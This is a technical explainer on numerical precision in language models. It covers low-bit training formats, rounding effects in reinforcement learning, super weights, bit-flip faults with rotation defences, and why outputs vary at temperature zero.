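Stochastic rounding works without a master copy of the weights. It rounds to one of the two neighbouring values at random, favouring the closer one. An update of 0.000001 is about 0.8% of the spacing between those values, so the weight has about a 0.8% chance of moving up by the whole spacing and otherwise stays where it is. The average movement therefore equals the update. The random errors partly cancel over many updates, and the typical error falls from 35% of the total movement after 1,000 updates to 11% after 10,000.

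For a number that the network uses only once, stochastic rounding is less accurate than rounding to the nearest value. If the exact number lies a fraction p of the way between two neighbouring values that are Δ apart, the variance of the stochastic rounding error is Δ²p(1 − p). Averaged over p, this is Δ²/6, twice the variance from rounding to the nearest value.

Another option, which *Lost in the bf16 Cast* also tests, is to store the part of each update that rounding removed and add it to the next update. According to the paper, even a single rounding can matter after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. The paper studies ternary models, which run with weights limited to three values but derive them from more precise stored numbers. Exporting those stored numbers in BF16 can undo most of the changes that fine-tuning made.

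### From sixteen bits to four

The first obstacle to training with fewer bits was range. FP16 turns numbers below about 0.00000003 into zero, and many gradients are that small. According to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Micikevicius and colleagues solved this in 2017 with loss scaling. The training program multiplies the loss by a large number S, which multiplies every gradient by S. It then divides the gradients by S just before updating the weights. With S = 65,536, a gradient of 0.00000001 becomes 0.00066, which FP16 stores accurately. Later programs adjust S automatically, lowering it whenever a gradient overflows. BF16 made loss scaling unnecessary and became the standard for large training runs.

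#### Eight bits

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in training DeepSeek-V3. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) states that no earlier large open model had been trained in FP8. DeepSeek chose a version of FP8 with three mantissa bits, so rounding can change a number by about 6%. Before the main run, the company tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from BF16 training over about a trillion tokens.

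The main difficulty was outliers. If a whole matrix shares one scale factor, a single very large number pushes the others to the bottom of the range, where they lose precision or round to zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each group of 128 activations and each 128 by 128 block of weights its own scale factor.

DeepSeek also had to limit rounding errors in sums. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, and DeepSeek's chips kept only about 14 bits of the running total. A small term added to a large total is lost to rounding, just as a small update is. In a test with 4,096 terms, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums into FP32 after every 128 terms.

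DeepSeek used BF16 or FP32 for the embeddings, output layer, normalisation, attention and the part that assigns tokens to experts (blocks of the network that each process only some of the tokens), because these parts are sensitive to rounding or need little computation. It kept the master weights and accumulated gradients in FP32.

*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes these special measures as evidence that earlier FP8 methods weren't stable enough to save money, and calls for rigorous comparisons between new FP8 methods and BF16.

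#### Four bits

NVIDIA's chips multiply numbers in NVFP4, a four-bit format, four to six times as fast as BF16 numbers. In 2025, the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4, and compared it with a model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run, and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model was two to three points behind on programming, which NVIDIA thinks may be noise in the tests.

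*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that training converged less well when the researchers left out any of four measures:

- About 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in BF16. When every linear layer used four bits, training diverged, because the last layers need more range and precision.
- Before computing the weight gradients, the program mixes the numbers in each group of 16, which spreads an outlier over all of them.
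- The forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. Otherwise the gradient would belong to a slightly different network.
- Gradients use stochastic rounding, while weights and activations round to the nearest value.

The last measure fits the variance calculation. Gradients add up over many steps, so a consistent bias would accumulate while random errors largely cancel. The forward pass uses each rounded number immediately and benefits from the smaller error.

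NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in 2026, has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens with much the same method. A second full run in BF16 would have been too expensive, so the researchers switched copies of the model to BF16 after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the four-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies' loss. At a loss of 1.3, a 0.4% gap means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability about 0.5% lower.

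| Model | Parameters | Format | Tokens | Gap in loss | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's trials | 16 and 230 billion | FP8 | about 1 trillion | below 0.25% | BF16 |
| NVIDIA's test model | 12 billion | NVFP4 | 10 trillion | below 1%, then slightly above 1.5% | FP8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | NVFP4 | 20 trillion | below 0.4% | BF16 for the last 74 billion tokens |

The gaps aren't directly comparable, since a copy that switches to BF16 late may not recover everything it lost earlier.

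In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the gap widened as the learning rate fell towards the end of the run. One possible reason is that rounding error matters more when steps are small, because large steps already move the weights around so much that rounding adds little. Switching to more bits late in training can reduce the gap, but doesn't necessarily improve task accuracy. NVIDIA made this switch after 19 trillion tokens with a smaller model from the same family as Nemotron 3 Ultra, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a lower loss but no sustained gain in task accuracy.

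#### Two failures

Nemotron 3 Ultra's training diverged twice. The first divergence came after about 8 trillion tokens, because NVIDIA had begun to sum the output layer's gradients in the 16-bit format BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. The model was also learning to predict tokens further ahead, through two extra blocks whose losses counted for only 5% each. BF16 has only seven mantissa bits, so rounding lost most of these blocks' small contributions to the gradient. Training became stable again after NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint and to FP32 sums.

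The cause of the second failure, at about 16 trillion tokens, is still unknown. Switching the whole model to BF16 didn't prevent it, so continued four-bit rounding probably didn't cause it. Going back to 15 trillion tokens and immediately starting to lower the learning rate helped, so NVIDIA shortened the run to 20 trillion.

The results suggest that adding up small numbers needs more bits than multiplying them. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a run that relied on this more heavily by using four-bit multiplications in every block, including the first and last, over about 4.5 trillion tokens. The run kept the master weights, the optimiser's averages and the gradient sums in FP32. Training was only about 20% faster than in BF16, a much smaller gain than the speed of the multiplications would suggest.

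### Longer training and compression

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) adds the effect of rounding:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E + δ.

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Training in low precision effectively reduces N. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to experiments, and δ is the damage from rounding the finished model. This damage grows with D, so beyond some point more training data makes the rounded model worse.

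*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that in Pythia models δ, the loss added by compression, was proportional to D^0.53, so doubling the training data increases it by 44%. Suppose that doubling the data lowers the uncompressed model's loss by 0.02. If compression added 0.03 to the loss before the doubling, it adds 0.043 afterward, and the compressed model still improves by 0.007. If it added 0.06 before, it adds 0.087 afterward, and the compressed model gets worse by 0.007. The fit covers models trained on up to 206 billion tokens, so applying it to a run of 20 trillion would mean extrapolating about a hundredfold.

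Rising curvature is a possible cause. In the quadratic model, the damage from rounding is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so the same rounding does more harm if curvature keeps rising during training. Kalra and colleagues found that critical sharpness rose through most of OLMo-2 7B's training, and pretraining methods that limit sharpness made compression less harmful. But both results concern the sharpest directions, while rounding errors spread over all directions.

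Quantisation-aware training can reduce the damage by rounding the weights during training so that the model can adapt. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the error from four-bit rounding still grew with the number of training tokens, though it shrank as models got larger. The paper presents the dependence on tokens as a departure from earlier laws.

In NVIDIA's runs, the gap between NVFP4 and BF16 was also smaller for the larger model. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap below 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and below 0.6% for one with 8 billion. The gap didn't show the same growth with more training data. When NVIDIA switched copies of Nemotron 3 Ultra to BF16, the initial gap was 0.27% after 5 trillion tokens, 0.28% after 10 trillion and 0.25% after 16 trillion.

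### Weights that stay the same in reinforcement learning

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the BF16 weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, 6% to 15% were unchanged. The comparison ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so it could miss a change to the next BF16 value in weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude.

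Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Each new model scored at least as well as the original, and no weight differed between the two by more than 0.0001. They suggest that reinforcement learning changes few weights because the model learns from text close to what it already produces.

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) offer a different explanation. They found that about 99% of the BF16 weights stay the same in a single training step, although about 99% of the gradients aren't zero. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, which was 0.000003, while a weight of 0.02 must move by 0.00006 to change in BF16. Supervised fine-tuning uses higher learning rates, but reinforcement learning became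 unstable above about 0.000005. Because so few weights change, a training program can send only the changed ones to the machines that generate answers, which reduces the transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes.

#### How much does rounding explain?

Rounding to BF16 can hide a single update, but updates accumulate in an FP32 master copy of the weights. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 rounds to the next BF16 value after about 21 updates in the same direction, each as large as the learning rate. If the BF16 weight is still unchanged after hundreds of updates, they must have mostly cancelled or been much smaller than the learning rate.

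*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that precision alone can't explain the unchanged weights. In its account, reinforcement learning mostly changes the same parts of a network whatever the data or algorithm, and BF16 hides the small changes elsewhere. Both sides cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that the effect largely disappears when the weights are in FP32.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. The overlap suggests that training favours certain regions, though rounding could produce part of it. BF16 values are closer together near zero, so the same small weights change most easily in every run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights falls as reinforcement learning continues, as expected if updates hidden by rounding gradually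 add up.

The lost updates can slow learning. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that the first round of training changed 1.16% of the weights in BF16 and 9.21% in FP16, whose values are eight times closer together. BF16 models learned more slowly than FP16 models at every learning rate tested. Stochastic rounding closed the gap. Doubling the learning rate also closed it, but made the weights drift about 1.5 times as far as in FP16. On competition mathematics, the BF16 models usually caught up later in training.

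### When two programs round differently

Reinforcement learning on language models usually involves one program that generates answers as fast as possible and another that computes gradients. Both use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, which affects the rounding. In BF16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The two programs therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer, and the gradient no longer matches the answers the model generates.

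The differences build up over a long answer. For a model with 4 billion parameters, *Relax* (2026) measured an average difference of 0.0122 in the log-probability of each token in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. If the differences are independent, they add up over 8,000 tokens to about 0.0122 × √8,000 ≈ 1.1 in BF16. The probabilities that the two programs compute for the whole answer then typically differ by a factor of three. In FP16, the factor is about 1.15.

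A standard correction weights each answer by the ratio of its two probabilities. This removes the bias, but for long answers the ratios vary so much that learning becomes slow. Limiting the ratios reduces the variation but brings back some of the bias.

#### The FP16 remedy

In 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* proposed using FP16 in both the training and inference programs. The researchers tested this in two software frameworks, on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A reliable training method should therefore eventually get the model to solve nearly all of them.

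| Method | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16, correction for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16, correction for each whole answer | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16, simple correction | 99% | Stable and fast |

Training in BF16 was also stable when the program that generated answers used FP32, but generation was then nearly three times slower. Without further training, the model scored about the same in BF16, FP16 and FP32, so rounding did little harm to a finished model. The instability came from training with two programs that rounded differently. The paper doesn't claim that FP16 is always best, since numbers in very large models might exceed its range.

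Later work partly supports using FP16 as a remedy. In *Relax*, the FP16 model began earning positive rewards after about 15 steps, compared with 30 for the other model, but both ended with similar rewards. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that FP16, with suitable scaling, tends to keep a model's answers varied.

#### The critics

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that the mismatch is mainly a problem of optimisation rather than precision. Discussing BF16 and FP16, they report that changing the format wasn't enough to prevent collapse. When they trained a model with 4 billion parameters, the mismatch stayed small at first, then grew along with the noise in the gradients, and accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps. Cutting the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 suppressed the mismatch with the same number format. If the mismatch were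 only fixed rounding noise, the learning rate shouldn't affect it.

They suggest that training moves the weights into regions of higher curvature, which amplify rounding errors, but they haven't tested this. Their own remedy is to start lowering the learning rate soon after the average answer length jumps, which happened well before the collapse. In their runs, lowering it then kept training stable and improved the best accuracy.

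The two explanations are compatible. The number format determines the initial size of the rounding differences, and the course of training affects how much they grow, so FP16 could delay a collapse in one experiment and prevent it in another. Part of FP16's advantage may also be unrelated to the mismatch, because BF16 still learned more slowly than FP16 when *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* eliminated the mismatch.

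## Faults and rounding differences in running models

A trained language model keeps most of its abilities when all its weights change slightly, as when developers add faint noise or store each weight in four bits. A hardware fault can change a single weight by a large amount, and the effect depends on which weight changes. Even without a fault, two runs of the same model can give different answers because they round numbers differently.

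### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, writes gibberish if a single weight, which they call a super weight, is removed. The table compares setting this weight to zero with setting 7,000 other large weights to zero, some of them larger than the super weight. A perplexity of 5.7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 5.7 tokens.

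| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight set to zero, its large activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Most of the models examined have no more than three super weights, and none has more than six. These weights usually sit in an early layer, in the matrix that produces the output of a feed-forward block. Each output is a sum of weights times inputs. A super weight multiplies an input that is already unusually large, so their product dominates the sum and creates a huge activation. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, then carry this activation through the rest of the network at the same size, regardless of the prompt.

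Setting the super weight to zero shrinks the activation by 75%. Restoring the activation by hand recovers only about two fifths of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Without the weight, the model favours common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

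#### The 2026 replication

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models, using published super-weight positions. ARC-Easy consists of four-option science questions, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
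|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and even more in OLMo-7B, yet OLMo-7B still answered most multiple-choice questions correctly. To do so, a model only has to assign the right option a higher probability than the other three, which may be possible even when it can no longer write coherent text.

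In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues set the two largest weights to zero, and almost nothing changed. Size alone therefore doesn't identify a super weight. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the five, are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. The five models may still have super weights, because the test didn't look for the large activations that reveal them.

Setting super weights to zero moves a model only a very short distance in weight space. If the largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.83, setting two weights to zero moves the model by at most 1.2. Noise with σ = 0.001 on all 1.28 billion weights would have a length of 36, but the noise experiments suggest that models mostly tolerate it. Such noise changes a super weight by only about 0.001, a tiny fraction of its value. Small changes to a super weight need not be harmful, and Yu and colleagues found that enlarging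 it somewhat can raise accuracy slightly.

Some models depend more than others on a single component. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one channel, a single coordinate of the activations, makes LLaDA-8B repeat itself endlessly whatever the prompt. Removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B lowers its accuracy only slightly. In models that divide their layers into experts, *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small set of experts that are crucial to the model.

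#### Training only the super weights

Training only these influential weights can make a model much worse. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 of them on ARC-Easy and kept all other weights fixed. Accuracy fell to 25 or 26% in both OLMo models, which is no better than guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 random positions in the same kind of matrix, OLMo-1B improved from 60.7% to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once.

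The failure may not be specific to super weights. The paper describes the trained weights in one place as the largest ones and in another as those that create large activations. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so most of the trained weights can't have been super weights.

Step length is a possible cause. The optimiser, a version of Adam, moves a weight by up to about the learning rate at each step, even where the loss curves steeply. A step that suits an ordinary weight can be far too long for a weight that multiplies a very large activation. About 35% of the updates changed a weight by more than 10% of its original value. All the training runs used a learning rate of 0.0001, so they don't show whether shorter steps would have worked.

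### Why bits differ in importance

How much a fault changes a weight depends on which bit it flips. The BF16 value nearest to 0.02 has a stored exponent of 121 and a mantissa of 1.28125, which gives 2^(121 − 127) × 1.28125 ≈ 0.02002. The table shows what this weight becomes when one of its 16 bits flips.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| Second exponent bit | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
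| Sixth exponent bit | 0.32 |
| Last exponent bit | 0.01001 |
| Sign bit | −0.02002 |
| First mantissa bit | 0.0278 |
| Last mantissa bit | 0.02014 |

Flipping the last mantissa bit changes the weight by 0.6%, while flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, which includes nearly all weights, so about one random flip in 16 produces an extremely large or infinite weight. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) points out that such values can cause numerical errors, which makes the fault easy to notice.

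Integer formats limit the damage from a flipped bit. INT8 stores each weight as an integer from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale that many weights share. Flipping one bit changes the integer by at most 128, and the weight stays within the range the scale allows.

### Random faults

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped each stored bit of the INT8 weights in the models' linear layers with a probability of 3 in 10,000. This flipped about 200,000 bits per trial in OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. The model's perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but in 26 of 500 it rose above 100, their threshold for severe failure, and in the worst trial it reached 6,442.

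They ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models.

| Model | Flipped bits per trial | Severe failures | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

These models thus keep working in most trials despite millions of flipped bits. The total disturbance is comparable to the noise in RandOpt. For Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the flips have a root-mean-square size of about 0.0015 per weight. But the flips change only 0.2% of the weights, by about 0.03 each, so a trial can go badly wrong if one of these large errors hits a critical weight.

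Liu and Chen traced representative failures in OPT-125M to single bits. The affected weights all multiplied the same activation channel, which reaches about 6 while neighbouring channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. An error Δw in a weight changes the output by xΔw, where x is the activation, so the same error has about 30 times the effect in that channel.

If every severe failure came from one critical bit, the failure rates would give a rough estimate of 180 critical bits among the 680 million in OPT-125M, and 115 among the 52 billion in Qwen2.5-7B. A single random flip would have about a 1 in 450 million chance of causing a severe failure in Qwen2.5-7B. How often a model fails in practice also depends on the hardware's error rate, which is probably far below the rate in this stress test.

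### One chosen bit

Guo and colleagues showed that flipping one chosen bit can disable a large model. They tested seven BF16 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before the flip, the models scored between 53% and 77% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After it, every model scored zero. They used 100 questions and reported the most damaging of three runs. Guessing would give 25%, so a score of zero suggests the models no longer produced valid answers.

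The changed weights stayed within the normal range of their layers, so a check for extreme values wouldn't detect the fault. When only INT8 weights could change, one flip was enough to push accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 tests.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, measured how much such bits vary. For each of three models, they took five lists of 64 suspected critical bits and flipped the bits one at a time, restoring the model after each flip.

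| Model | Flips that raised perplexity to 1,000 or more | Flips that removed at least half of MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 69 of 320 | 2 of 320 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3 of 320 | 3 of 320 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 of 320 | 120 of 320 |

The last column makes Llama-2-7B look more robust than it is. Its accuracy starts at only 47.1%, so falling to chance would remove just 47% of it. The number of flips that removed at least a tenth of the accuracy was 85 for Llama-2-7B, 123 for Mistral-7B and only 5 for Gemma-2-2B. Wang and colleagues judge Gemma-2-2B the least vulnerable overall. They suspect that its activations have less extreme outliers, but haven't tested this.

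Some flips made a model give the same output, such as a line break or the letter A, to most questions. In Llama-2-7B, at least 14 flips did this while reducing accuracy by less than a tenth. A developer who monitors only accuracy could miss such a fault, but counting how often each answer occurs would reveal it.

### Protection against faults

One protection is to spread out the large activations that amplify errors. A linear layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W. For any rotation Q, the product stays the same if the program rotates both:

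XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The rotation mixes the channels. If it spreads one activation of 6 evenly over the 768 channels of OPT-125M, each channel receives 6/√768 ≈ 0.22, about the size of an ordinary activation. An error in one stored weight is then no longer multiplied by an input of 6. NVIDIA's four-bit training method mixes numbers in a similar way to reduce rounding errors.

With Liu and Chen's rotation, none of the four larger models failed in 1,000 trials, and perplexity never exceeded 15.52. The improvement is clear for Qwen2.5-7B, which had 34 failures without protection, but it could be due to chance for the other three, which had only one or two. An earlier rotation method, developed for compression, worked about as well against random faults.

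The rotation also helped when the flipped bits were deliberately chosen. Without it, 2 to 18 flips pushed perplexity above 100 in the eight models tested. With it, OPT-125M withstood 78 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B withstood 98, while the other six models stayed below the threshold for all 100 flips in the test. The method adds less than 0.6% to storage, 5 to 14% to the time for reading a prompt and 0.5 to 10% to the time for generating each token. It protects only the weights of linear layers, and a fault in a shared scale factor could still change many weights at once.

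Super weights need to be handled separately during compression. Yu and colleagues kept the few super weights and their activations in high precision and rounded everything else to the nearest value, which made simple rounding competitive with more elaborate methods.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Rounding also varies in models without faults. At temperature zero, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it always chooses the token with the highest logit and so should give the same answer each time.

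The AI company Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same numbers every time. Its September 2025 article, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, used this result to reject the common explanation that outputs vary between runs because a graphics processor's parallel cores may finish in a different order each time.

The company traced the differences to batch size instead. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum among several cores and add the partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The results look random to the user because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

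Running a prompt in a batch doesn't always change the model's output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt, run through Qwen3-8B alone and in four different batches. Three of the batches gave the same text as the prompt alone, but a batch of eight identical prompts gave different text from token 58 onwards.

#### How a tiny difference grows

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two runs that matched up to a point in an answer and then diverged. At that point, one run gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

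The odds in the first run correspond to a difference of 0.125 between the two logits. This equals the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32, so the logits were probably one rounding step apart in the first run and tied in the second. Once the runs produce different words, they continue from different texts, and nothing forces them to converge again.

Longer answers contain more near-ties. If rounding flipped one token in 5,000, a 200-token answer would stay the same 96% of the time, but an 8,000-token answer would do so only 20% of the time. Models that write out long reasoning should therefore vary most.

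Yuan and colleagues measured this with four models in 12 settings, which combined two processor types, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The next table gives the standard deviations across these settings for AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The first two models reason at length before answering.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Tokens per answer, BF16 | Tokens per answer, FP16 | Tokens per answer, FP32 |
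|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15% | 5.74% | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60% | 6.00% | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71% | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92% | 1.30% | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The variation in accuracy is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation of the first model's accuracy in BF16 was 1.04%, though the length of its answers still varied by 2,774 tokens. Rounding doesn't necessarily make the model worse on average, since either of two nearly tied tokens may lead to a correct answer.

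Even so, it can mislead anyone who compares two models using one run of each. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that developers also rely on repeatable answers when they test software for regressions or use one model to grade another.

#### Fixes and their cost

More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but does all calculations in FP32, so the weights take half the memory of FP32 storage. However, FP32 arithmetic is much slower, as the reinforcement-learning experiments on FP16 showed. It also doesn't remove every difference, and a small variation remained on MATH500. For evaluations that use random sampling, Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs and error bars instead.

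A method that needs less computation uses FP32 only for the last layer, and only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) found that BF16 and FP16 gave different texts for 49 to 100% of prompts on the same hardware. On one processor type, the method raised the share of identical answers by 22 to 36 percentage points and added about 4% to the running time. It stopped helping with batches of eight or more, because most of the error then came from earlier layers.

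Thinking Machines Lab removes the cause by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In 1,000 runs of one prompt, the usual software gave 80 different answers, while the company's fix gave the same answer every time. In one speed test, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built a repeatable mode on this work.

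Fixing the order of addition on one machine doesn't guarantee the same answer on another type of processor, which may divide the sums differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) therefore measures differences between repeated runs on the same type of processor separately from differences between the texts produced on three types. Making the order independent of the batch brings the first measure to zero, but the second can still be above zero.
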